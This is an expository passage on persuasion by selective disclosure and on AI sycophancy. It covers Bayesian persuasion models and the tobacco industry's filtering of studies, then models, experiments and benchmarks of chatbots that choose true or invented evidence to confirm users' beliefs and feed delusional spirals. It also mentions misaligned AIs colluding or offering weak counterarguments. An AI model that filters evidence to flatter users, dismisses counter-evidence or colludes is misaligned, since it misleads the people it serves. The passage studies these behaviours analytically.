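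Experiments give some reason to doubt that people behave like the aware reader, even in simpler settings. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, one participant played a researcher who could use private information to manipulate which sample was studied, and another played an evaluator who decided whether to approve the result. The researchers behaved as game theory predicted, but the evaluators departed significantly from its predictions. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

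Personalisation makes the rule harder to guess, since a source that knows its readers can pick different reports for each one. A sycophantic chatbot, for example, may pick whatever suits the user's existing opinion. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) studies companies and political campaigns that use personal data to decide what to disclose to whom. It finds that the practice can benefit both senders and receivers. The effects depend on how much the senders compete and whether receivers are wary of senders collecting their data.

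### Persuading a reader who knows the whole strategy

A source can get a reader to do what it wants even if the reader knows exactly how it operates and it hides nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so he convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. (At exactly 50 per cent, either verdict is equally good for him, and the model assumes he convicts.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full result of any investigation, but the prosecutor decides what to investigate and how.

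If the investigation were perfectly revealing, the judge would convict 30 defendants in a hundred. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees that result knows that the chance of guilt is exactly 50 per cent, and convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants in a hundred, despite knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

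The judge is not deceived in any ordinary sense. A rational reader's expected posterior must equal the prior, a condition that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. Here the judge ends with a 50 per cent probability of guilt in 60 per cent of cases and zero in the rest, which averages to the prior of 30 per cent. A source therefore cannot raise the judge's average confidence in guilt. The prosecutor still gains, because the judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt reaches a threshold. The judge gains nothing, because 70 per cent of the verdicts are right, the same share as if the judge acquitted everyone without an investigation.

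This result depends on the prosecutor controlling how much evidence there is. If someone repeated the same investigation five times, with independent results, only about one of the 70 innocent defendants would look guilty every time. More exposure to new evidence would defeat the strategy, so the prosecutor investigates once and stops. The result also depends on commitment, which means that the sender cannot distort or conceal a finding after seeing it. The advocate in the drug example distorts or conceals findings every day. Kamenica and Gentzkow, who assume commitment, apply their model to lobbying groups that decide which studies to fund. A company that commissions one safety test of its own product, designed to be just reassuring enough, is in much the same position.

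### How much a truthful rival has to supply

Suppose an impartial source also sends the naive reader trial reports chosen at random. On average, each of its reports moves the reader 0.081 towards the truth, while each report from the two-report advocate moves the reader 0.114 away. If both publish at the same rate, the reader therefore moves away from the truth on average. To reverse this, the impartial source has to get more than 1.4 reports to the reader for every one from the advocate. If the advocate never runs out of unfavourable reports, each one moves the reader by the full 0.405, and the impartial source needs more than five.

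A truthful AI could respond by selecting evidence too, and it would still be truthful because it would state only what is accurate. If it has two reports a day to choose from, it can show a favourable one on 84 per cent of days, which moves the naive reader 0.276 a day towards the truth. Against an advocate who also has two reports, the reader still moves a net 0.162 a day towards the truth, exactly as much as if two impartial sources each showed one random report a day.

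With ten reports each, the reader sees one report supporting each side on 99.4 per cent of days, and the two cancel out, so the truthful side's net advantage is only 0.005 a day. At that rate, a reader who starts at 50 per cent needs about 950 days to become 99 per cent sure of the truth, compared with 28 days when each side has two reports. The extra reports help both sides find one that suits them, but they help the wrong side more, because with two reports each it found none on 36 per cent of days, compared with 16 per cent for the truthful side.

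A truthful advocate can win with fewer reports than its opponent. With six reports a day it outweighs an opponent with ten, because it is less likely to find nothing that supports the truth among its six than the opponent is to find nothing against the truth among its ten. With five reports it loses narrowly, and with two it loses by 0.125 a day, even though both sides show only accurate reports.

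Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that competition between AI systems might not stay even, because the smarter ones could use their gains to improve their position. Binder is thinking mainly of systems that persuade people by arranging deals that benefit them and offering true evidence that the deals are worthwhile. But an advantage in searching for evidence could build up in the same way.

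Both advocates could instead show everything. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker needs less prior knowledge and sophistication, because each side wants to show any report the other wants to hide. If both advocates in the drug example see the same ten reports and can show as many as they like, the reader gets all ten, and even a naive reader moves 0.811 a day towards the truth. Limiting each side to one report reduces this to 0.005. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in other settings, only competition combined with a sophisticated and sceptical reader is enough.

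A rival must also be willing and able to correct the record. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, doubts that either condition would hold by default, since AI systems with different goals might still collude and might never see each other's work. Its hypothetical example is a politician who asks an AI system for evidence against the system's own claim and gets the weakest counterarguments available. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other assume that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found mixed support for this assumption, which is little help here because filtered evidence contains no lie to refute.

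### When competition brings out the truth

Economists have also asked what happens when several sources design investigations, as the prosecutor did, rather than picking from a pile of reports. Suppose the courtroom also has a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal. The prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge 50 per cent sure of guilt. The defence can add a test that proves guilt in 0.2 per cent of these cases and lowers the probability to 49.9 per cent in the rest, where the judge then acquits. The prosecutor can answer with a test that proves a few of those defendants innocent and puts the others back at 50 per cent. Until the judge knows the truth, one side can always gain by adding another test, so the only stable outcome is full revelation.

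Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica proved in 2017 that, in a standard model of this kind, adding senders cannot reduce the information revealed. Each sender can add to what the others reveal and can never take anything away. Li and Norman (2018), in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, identify three assumptions behind the result:

- Senders can correlate their evidence however they like, for instance by retesting exactly the cases that a rival's test flagged.
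- They all reveal their information simultaneously.
- None of them randomises between strategies.

Li and Norman construct examples showing that adding a sender can lose information when any one of these assumptions fails. Direct opposition between senders removes some of this risk. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) studies rivals who run independent investigations and have exactly opposed interests. Most such preferences lead to full revelation. With only two possible answers, every equilibrium is fully revealing as long as at least one sender has a nontrivial preference over what the receiver believes.

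The assumption that senders disclose simultaneously is doubtful for fact-checkers and for chatbots that people consult after seeing a claim elsewhere. *Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021) models senders who disclose in turn, as the opposing economists did in the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions when they analysed the same data and then rebutted each other. Adding a sender who moves first cannot reduce the information revealed, but adding one later can, because earlier senders change what they disclose in anticipation of the new sender. Letting senders speak again usually reveals nothing more. Disclosure in turn is never more informative than simultaneous disclosure, and it is always less informative when there are only two possible answers.

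This should not discourage anyone from publishing a correction. In the model, one argument can convey any amount of information, so a sender doesn't need a second turn. Real rebuttals often introduce facts that would not fit into the first argument, and Li and Norman acknowledge that their model omits such limits.

All these results also assume that the reader knows which source supplied each report. *Babel* (Kwiek, 2025) removes that assumption. Each sender chooses a way of reporting, and the receiver sees one randomly chosen sender's message without learning whose it is. A sender can then reduce the total information by adding noise. Suppose half of the drug reports a reader sees come from an impartial source, and the other half come from a source that favours the drug in half of its reports, whether or not the drug works. If the reports are labelled by source, an aware reader ignores the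 useless ones and has an average drift of 0.041 per report. Without labels, the average drift is 0.020. A source with a large stock of trials could produce this noise using only true reports, by showing equal numbers for and against the drug.

Kwiek finds that two anonymous senders may reveal nothing when their interests are almost exactly opposed, whereas Ravindran and Cui find that identifiable senders usually reveal everything. Kwiek mentions AI-driven news aggregators and anonymous bots as hiding who said what. A chatbot that blends several sources into one answer similarly hides this from its user, unless the answer attributes each claim.

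Competition can also work well when the senders are selling something. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) considers similar senders who compete for one customer by revealing the quality of their own proposals. As the number of senders grows, each reveals more, and in the limit each reveals everything. This model might describe AI companies publishing test results to win customers. It fits a belief contest less well, because there the sources argue about the same fact and may not care whether the reader comes back.

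*Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) compared one sender with two in the laboratory. The two senders together revealed more than the single sender did, and receivers earned more, but the senders revealed less than the full information that theory predicts.

### Sharing real studies to mislead

The closest model to the advocate in the drug example comes from the history of tobacco. In 1953, after the press had reported that cigarette tar gave mice tumours, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to use science to counter such findings. In 1954, their research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest. Some of the research the industry promoted came from independent scientists.

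Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulate this strategy in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. As in O'Connor and Weatherall's model of polarization, scientists test a new treatment that is better than the familiar one, which works half the time. Here, though, they trust each other's results and update by Bayes' rule. Policy makers, who start out doubting the new treatment, run no tests but hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and forwards to the policy makers only those that happen to make the new treatment look worse. The propagandist invents no results and does not influence the scientists.

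In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the falsehood. Weatherall and colleagues describe the scientists' and the propagandist's influence on a policy maker as a tug of war. If the propagandist pulls harder on average, a longer debate among scientists gives the propagandist more studies to forward. More exposure to evidence then strengthens the policy makers' false belief, even though every study is real.

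The outcome depends on how many scientists a policy maker hears directly and on how large the treatment's advantage is. The balance is easy to calculate on the log-odds scale. Suppose every scientist tests the new treatment on ten patients at a time, and the propagandist forwards every study in which fewer than five recover. The table gives the share of scientists that a naive policy maker must hear directly to drift towards the truth. This share depends on whether a study counts twice when it reaches the policy maker from both a scientist and the propagandist.

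| How often the new treatment works | Share needed if repeats count twice | Share needed if the policy maker ignores repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 79% | 44% |
| 60% | 24% | 19% |
| 70% | 3% | 3% |

Weatherall and colleagues allow double counting because repetition does make evidence more influential. They also ran the simulations without it and got similar results, but the propagandist was weaker, particularly against policy makers who heard many scientists.

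Small studies help the propagandist because they more often come out wrong by chance. If the treatment works 60 per cent of the time and each study has only one patient, the propagandist wins even against a policy maker who hears every scientist, provided the policy maker counts a result again when the propagandist repeats it. With very large studies, the propagandist finds almost no misleading results to forward. Hiring more scientists doesn't necessarily help the policy maker. A policy maker who listens to a fixed number of them gains nothing from the others, while the propagandist gets more misleading results to choose from.

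The industry's other tactic was to fund its own research and publish only the results that suited it. Small studies work best for this too. Suppose a treatment works 55 per cent of the time, and a propagandist who wants to discredit it has the money to test 1,000 patients. The propagandist could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish about 450 failures, whereas a single study of all 1,000 would very probably support the treatment and leave nothing to publish. Weatherall and colleagues argue that sharing other people's results is often the better strategy, since it is cheap, less risky and harder to detect.

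A subtler method is to influence which questions scientists ask. Tobacco money supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. This important finding helped the tobacco industry by drawing attention to another cause of the disease. An AI system could do the same by answering a question about smoking with accurate facts about asbestos. Limiting an AI to accurate claims, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did in some experiments, would not prevent this.

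The main assumption behind these results is that policy makers apply Bayes' rule correctly to every study but never allow for how it reached them. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers could adjust for filtering, or spot a propagandist whose results look statistically different from everyone else's. But they warn that some reasonable-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources cause lasting polarization. They also recommend running fewer, larger studies and having scientists combine small ones before publishing them. The simulations make it more plausible that the tobacco strategy delayed regulation, because they isolate the strategy from the industry's political donations and the popularity of smoking, but they cannot establish that it did.

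People can filter evidence without bad intentions. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving each side roughly equal time. Weatherall and colleagues replace the propagandist with a journalist who shares one result for each side in every round. Policy makers still tend towards the truth, because results that favour the better treatment are stronger on average, but in many settings they approach it much more slowly. Sharing one result for each side never did better than sharing two results at random.

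If the new treatment works 60 per cent of the time and each study has ten patients, a balanced pair of studies moves a naive reader only about a quarter as far as a random pair. In the simpler drug example, where every report has the same strength, a balanced pair doesn't move the reader at all. A journalist, or a chatbot asked for both sides of a question, could avoid the problem by adding that out of every hundred ten-patient studies, about 63 favour the new treatment, 17 favour the old one and 20 are tied.

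## Checking whether the AI shapes evidence to fit the user's beliefs

The advocate against the drug wanted every reader to reach the same answer, but a sycophantic chatbot supports whichever answer the user already leans towards. It can therefore filter evidence without favouring any particular answer itself. Two papers from February 2026 model how this affects a Bayesian user. One tracks beliefs across a population, and the other simulates individual conversations, including some with a bot that never says anything false.

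### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a user who tells a chatbot which answer they favour and then receives more evidence. The user names each answer with a probability equal to their belief in it, so someone who is 30 per cent sure that the drug works says so 30 per cent of the time. An impartial chatbot ignores the user's answer and passes on a report from the true process. A sycophantic chatbot produces a report that would be typical if the user's answer were right. The user treats either report as fair evidence.

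Suppose the drug does work and the user starts at 30 per cent. One exchange with the sycophantic chatbot goes as follows:

1. With probability 0.3 the user says that the drug works, and the next report is then favourable with probability 0.6. Otherwise the user says that it does not work, and the next report is favourable with probability 0.4. The overall chance of a favourable report is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46.
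2. By Bayes' rule, a favourable report raises the user's belief to 0.18/0.46, or 39.1 per cent. An unfavourable one lowers it to 0.12/0.54, or 22.2 per cent.
3. The average belief afterwards is 0.46 × 39.1 + 0.54 × 22.2 = 30 per cent, which is where it began.

The chance of a favourable report, 0.46, is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. They cancel for any starting belief and any kind of evidence. The chatbot supplies exactly the mix of reports the user expected, so its reports cannot move the user's belief on average. An impartial chatbot would send a favourable report with probability 0.6, which would raise the average belief to 32.4 per cent after one report and towards 100 per cent in the long run.

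Individual users' beliefs do change. If a user sticks to the answer they first named, the AI keeps generating reports as if that answer were true, and by the argument behind Savage's theorem, the user becomes certain of it. Out of 100 users who start at 30 per cent, about 30 become certain that the drug works and 70 become certain that it does not, so the average is still 30 per cent. The split is the same if users choose again which answer to name before every report, and it does not depend on whether the drug works.

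The claim about the average depends on users naming answers in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 users named the answer they thought more likely and stuck to it, they would all become certain that the drug does not work.

### The 2-4-6 experiment

To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people for a version of a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people first guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, each participant saw a sequence, proposed a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences, and its instructions differed for each of five groups. The table covers four of the groups.

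| Sequences the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Even numbers that broke the participant's proposed rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Even numbers that fitted the participant's proposed rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| GPT-5.1's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In the fifth group, where the chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about which sequences to show, 11.8 per cent of participants found the rule.

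The gap between random sequences and the default chatbot is large and statistically clear, although Batista and Griffiths had not listed that comparison among their hypotheses in advance. Some comparisons they had listed gave weaker results. Participants who saw confirming sequences did not find the rule significantly less often than those who saw disconfirming ones. The default chatbot did significantly worse than disconfirming sequences only on a one-sided test. The default chatbot and the confirming instructions did not differ significantly in either discovery or confidence. A further test classed the two as equivalent, but its margin for discovery rates was nearly 12 percentage points, and the rates themselves were below 10 per cent.

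The confidence results support the theory better. People who saw evidence that fitted their guess grew surer of it, and people who saw random sequences lost most of their confidence. More of the random group dropped out before giving a final rating (16 per cent, against 2 per cent of the confirming group), but too few to explain the 62-point gap between random sequences and the default chatbot. Fair evidence led people to doubt a wrong guess well before it led them to the rule, which about 70 per cent of the random group still had not found when the task ended.

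### A conversation that feeds on itself

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, wanted to explain a more extreme outcome. Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed that he was trapped in a false universe. Their model reduces such a conversation to rounds of four steps:

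1. The user states an opinion about H, choosing each answer with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The bot privately draws some facts that bear on H. In the simulations there are two.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives the report that most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated. Otherwise it picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully.
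4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

In the simulations, H is true and each fact favours H with probability 0.6, as in the drug trials. Users start out 50 per cent sure of H. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates from 0 to 1, and counted how many users ever became 99 per cent sure that H is false.

They paired each of two kinds of bot with each of two kinds of user. One bot may invent facts when it replies sycophantically, while the other only selects among true ones. A naive user assumes the bot is impartial. An informed user knows how sycophantic replies work but not how often they occur, so has to estimate both H and π from the conversation.

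| | Bot that may invent facts | Bot that only selects true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | False certainty becomes more common as π rises, reaching half of users when every reply is sycophantic | Less common, but still rises with π |
| Informed user | Much less common. Above the impartial baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then falls | Also uncommon, but above the baseline for π of 0.2 or more |

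Chandra and colleagues also tried a bot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled fewer naive users than the sycophantic bot did at every rate above zero. Sycophancy therefore does more harm than false statements alone, because a user who has begun to believe a falsehood states it more often and gets more support for it.

### How true facts produce a false certainty

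A factual bot must choose from facts that mostly favour the truth. While a user is undecided, the bot looks for support for H in half of its sycophantic replies and for evidence against H in the other half. These balance out, so 40 per cent of reports are unfavourable to H, just as they would be from an impartial source. The danger is that a user may by chance receive three more unfavourable than favourable reports, which is enough to take them from 50 to 77 per cent sure of the falsehood. From then on the user mostly states the falsehood, so the bot mostly looks for facts that support it.

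Take a naive user who is so firmly convinced that they state the falsehood every time. An impartial reply is unfavourable to H with probability 0.4. A sycophantic reply is unfavourable with probability 0.64, like a report from the advocate who had two to choose from. The share of unfavourable reports is

0.4 × (1 − π) + 0.64 × π = 0.4 + 0.24π.

This passes one-half when π is greater than 5/12, or about 42 per cent. Below that rate, even a firmly convinced user drifts back towards the truth, so the long-run exposure argument holds even with a good deal of sycophancy. Above it, the user drifts further from the truth, and some users never return to it.

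Users who are less convinced sometimes state the true answer, so it takes more sycophancy to push them away.

| User's belief in the falsehood | Share of sycophantic replies above which the user drifts further from the truth |
|---|---|
| 70% or less | No share is high enough |
| 75% | 83% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 99% | 43% |
| Almost 100% | 42% |

In a conversation with no time limit, an undecided user talking to a factual bot that is sycophantic in every reply has about a 15 per cent chance of becoming 99 per cent sure of the falsehood at some point. With an impartial bot, the chance is 0.8 per cent.

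A chatbot trained on much of the internet would probably have more than two facts to choose from per reply. With three, the threshold for a firmly convinced user falls from 42 to 26 per cent, and with five it falls to 19 per cent. As the number of facts grows, the threshold approaches one-sixth, the same as for a bot that makes its facts up. A ban on invention therefore protects naive users very little when there are plenty of true facts on both sides. Lopsided evidence protects them better, because if 80 per cent of facts favoured the truth, a factual bot choosing between two could never reverse the drift, however sycophantic it was.

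### What informed users can and cannot notice

An informed user can catch a sycophantic bot by noticing that its replies follow the user's opinions, which is easy when the bot invents evidence. Suppose an undecided user states each answer about half the time. An impartial bot's reports would agree with the user half the time, so ten agreements in a row would happen in about one conversation in a thousand. A bot that can invent evidence agrees all ten times if every reply is sycophantic. A sycophantic bot limited to two true facts sometimes has none that suits the user, so it agrees in only about 74 per cent of replies. After ten rounds it has typically agreed seven times, and an impartial bot agrees at least that often in 17 per cent of conversations. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this kind of difference explains why selecting facts misleads informed users more than inventing evidence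 does.

Sycophancy is hardest to detect when the user always takes the same side. If H is true and a factual bot is sycophantic in five replies out of six, a user who keeps stating the falsehood gets reports against H 60 per cent of the time. An impartial bot would produce the same record if H were false. The user can tell the two cases apart by arguing for H, because the sycophantic bot then favours H in 80 per cent of its reports and the impartial bot in only 40 per cent. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, recommend a similar test. The user opens several separate conversations from a neutral position, with a slight lean in each, and checks whether the evidence changes with the lean.

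Informed users are far safer than the paper's title suggests. Because they understand how the evidence arises, their average odds on the falsehood stay constant, as in the proof of Savage's theorem. Those odds start at 1, so at most one user in 99 can ever reach odds of 99 to 1. The risk may be higher at a particular sycophancy rate, but its average over all the rates the user considers possible cannot exceed about 1 per cent. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter at this scale, quoting Sam Altman of OpenAI, "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". That is a serious public health argument about rare disasters, but the model gives no reason to expect most people who understand sycophancy to end up believing falsehoods.

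### How sycophantic current models are

Chandra and colleagues took their rough sycophancy rate for leading models, 50 to 70 per cent, from the 2025 benchmark SycEval. Newer tests give a wider range of rates.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that SycEval counts any change of answer as sycophancy, including justified ones. They had a simulated user put pressure on eight models over five replies, in 390 everyday scenarios. Sycophantic failures occurred in 26 per cent of conversations with Grok 4.6, the lowest rate, 27 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, and 64 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest. The most common failure was giving way to pressure. Models weighed evidence unfairly, the failure closest to what the factual bot does, in 18 per cent of conversations on average. Telling the models to put accuracy first cut the overall rate to 3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and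 7 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but all eight models then ignored or misdescribed the user's feelings more often.

These figures cannot be used directly in the model, because they are rates per conversation and π is a rate per reply. If each of the five replies failed independently at the same rate, failures in 26 to 64 per cent of conversations would mean failures in only about 6 to 19 per cent of replies, well below 5/12. But failures are not independent. Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94 per cent of them came after the first reply, so the failure rate probably rises as the conversation goes on.

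Tests with longer conversations support this. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who made a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. The table gives the share of 100 false beliefs that each tested model had endorsed outright by the end, including a few that it got wrong from the start.

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
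| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |

Tang and colleagues analysed cases where a model gave in and its reasoning was readable. In 50 to 89 per cent of these cases, the reasoning still contained the correct answer, so better knowledge alone would not have prevented those failures. Few real users argue this persistently, but people in a delusional spiral may.

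Tests disagree about which models are worst. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) compares how often 17 models reverse their stance. Gemini 3 Flash has the lowest rate, at 5.3 per cent, and the small open model Mistral-7B has the highest, at 55.7 per cent. More capable models generally have lower rates, yet a later Gemini model has the worst score in FIGS. One difficulty is that a user's opinion can be real evidence, so a model that moves a little towards a user who disagrees may be reasoning well. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophancy from reasonable updating by giving a model the same opinion twice, once as the user's and once as somebody else's. It counts as sycophancy only the extra movement when the opinion is the user's.

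Sycophancy about personal conduct is also common, though it is harder to score as true or false. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found it in leading systems. The Decoder reports that the 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

### Users who expect the slant

The most direct challenge to both models is an experiment with a no-AI control group. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided at once, while others talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

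The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a factual bot with two facts would support an undecided user that often if half of its replies were sycophantic, which is above the 5/12 threshold. The comparison is rough, because considerations differ in weight and most of the decisions had no correct answer. The chatbot narrowed the gap between the choices of users with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, although even on this rough comparison naive users should have moved apart. Of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the gap would widen.

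Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, as an aware reader discounts an advocate. Two findings fit this. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, so that 77 per cent of its considerations supported the participant, the narrowing almost disappeared. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than people who used it less, perhaps because they had learned what to expect. The second finding is a correlation, and frequent users may differ in other ways.

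The result is compatible with Batista and Griffiths's experiment because the two studies used different comparisons. In the 2-4-6 task, the default chatbot did much worse than an impartial source. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot, and theirs gave participants real information as well as a slant. On questions with a correct answer, it made participants more accurate. A sycophantic AI can therefore improve on a user's unaided judgement and still do much worse than a source that selects evidence fairly.

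This good news may not hold for every belief. Participants had just met these decisions and talked about each for a few minutes, so they had little to defend and no time for their beliefs to spiral. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake. They also give a reason to doubt that the problem is getting worse. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including some released by September 2026. Every model raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but the average imbalance had not risen since 2024.

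### Evidence from outside the conversation

Both February models also give the user only one source, and outside evidence can change the outcome considerably. Suppose a naive user is firmly convinced of the falsehood and half of a factual bot's replies are sycophantic. If the bot has two facts to choose from, 52 per cent of its reports are unfavourable to H, and each reply moves the user 0.016 away from the truth on the log-odds scale. One impartial outside report moves the user back 0.081, which cancels five replies. If the bot always has a suitable fact available, 70 per cent of its reports are unfavourable, and the user needs two outside reports to cancel each reply.

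Ghosh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with different mathematics. In their model, a user's own scepticism pulls belief back to the middle, while the chatbot's agreement pushes it outwards. The strength of this push depends on how strongly the chatbot echoes the user, multiplied by how much the user likes flattery. Past a critical strength, belief settles far to one side and stays there, though strong, authentic outside evidence can dislodge it. A chatbot that picks facts to fit the user's belief is harder to overcome than one that makes things up.

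Chat logs from people who developed delusions suggest that outside evidence may meet resistance. According to *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), users endorsed a delusion in 15 per cent of their messages, and chatbots did so in 29 per cent of theirs. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs better than one in which only users influenced chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5 per cent of messages, and sometimes dismissed counter-evidence when users raised it. A chatbot that dismisses outside evidence changes what that evidence means to the user, and neither February model includes this effect. These logs come from conversations that had already gone wrong, so they cannot show how common such conversations are.

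Checking answers elsewhere may also discourage sycophancy, depending on which answers users check. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its AI to seem as reliable on every topic as it is on the ones it advertises. Suppose a user expects a diet to take off 2 kilograms, and the evidence an AI finds points to 6. A highly reliable AI might put 90 per cent of the weight on that evidence and answer 5.6. A less reliable AI should give it only 50 per cent and answer 4. Answers far from what the user expects look reliable, so if nobody ever checks, the company does best to raise the less reliable AI's answer to about 4.7, which is the opposite of sycophancy because it moves the answer away from the user's belief.

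Checking every answer equally often reduces this exaggeration but does not end it. If users mainly check answers that surprise them, they rarely check answers close to what they already believe. When the difference in checking is large enough, the company does best by shifting some answers towards the user's belief, even though nobody rewards agreement. Users can remove this incentive by checking expected answers as often as surprising ones, but no pattern of checking in the model makes plain honesty the company's best policy.

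## Checking who actually hears the truthful source

The fourth premise of the long-run exposure argument is that people keep seeing accurate evidence, even when they would rather not. The convergence theorems assume that every agent sees all the evidence. But real readers choose what to read, and even a perfectly rational reader can choose to stop reading an accurate source.

### Learners who stop too soon

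Economists study this choice with the two-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with two levers that each pay out at their own rate. A gambler can learn a lever's rate only by pulling it. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied the idea to a shop that doesn't know how customers will respond to its prices. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows the best possible policy is certain to learn the truth eventually, and the answer is generally no.

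*Experimentation in a Duopoly* (Fishman and Gandal, 1992) gives a version that can be checked by hand. Suppose a seller sets a price in each of two periods, and either all customers will pay up to $10 or all will pay up to $15. The seller thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that they will pay $15. Charging $15 in the first period would settle the question, but the seller would expect only 0.4 × 15 = $6 per customer in that period and 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = $12 in the second, or $18 in total. Charging $10 in both periods brings in a certain $20, so the seller does that and learns nothing, because customers buy at $10 in either case. Rothschild called this the persistence of error.

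The same reasoning applies to a reader choosing between sources. Suppose a familiar website gives satisfying answers half the time. A new chatbot is either good and gives satisfying answers 60 per cent of the time, or poor and gives them 40 per cent of the time. The reader initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the chatbot is good, and can consult one source at a time.

After one disappointing answer, the reader is 40 per cent sure that the chatbot is good and expects 48 per cent of its answers to satisfy. That is worse than the website, but another try may still be worthwhile, because the reader would benefit from a good chatbot for a long time. After two disappointing answers, the reader is 31 per cent sure. A reader who values each future answer at 90 per cent of the one before should now stop using the chatbot permanently.

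In this example, a reader's best policy is always to quit once disappointing answers outnumber satisfying ones by some margin d. The chance that a good chatbot ever reaches that margin is (0.4/0.6)^d. More patient readers allow a larger margin.

| Value of the next answer relative to the present one | Margin at which the reader quits | Readers who abandon a good chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the present answer matters) | 1 | 67% |
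| 0.9 | 2 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 11 | 1% |

These readers reason correctly. Those who quit at a margin of two put the chance that they have abandoned a good chatbot at 31 per cent, and 31 per cent of them have. But their lasting errors run in one direction, because readers who overrate a poor chatbot keep using it and find out, while those who underrate a good one stop collecting the evidence that would correct them. The result depends on impatience. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites a 1981 proof by Kelly that learning is complete when the learner does not discount the future.

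An accurate source does worse than this, because accurate answers don't always satisfy readers. Suppose a reader's mistaken beliefs make one good answer in twelve look wrong, so that the good chatbot satisfies 55 per cent of the time instead of 60. The share of readers who quit at a margin of two rises from 44 to 67 per cent. If the chatbot satisfies half the time or less, every such reader eventually quits. Once readers quit, their beliefs about the subject stay where they are. The sceptic in the drug example started at 10 per cent and would have reached 99.7 per cent after a hundred typical reports, but stays at 20 per cent if they quit after ten.

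### Seeing less of a source without losing it

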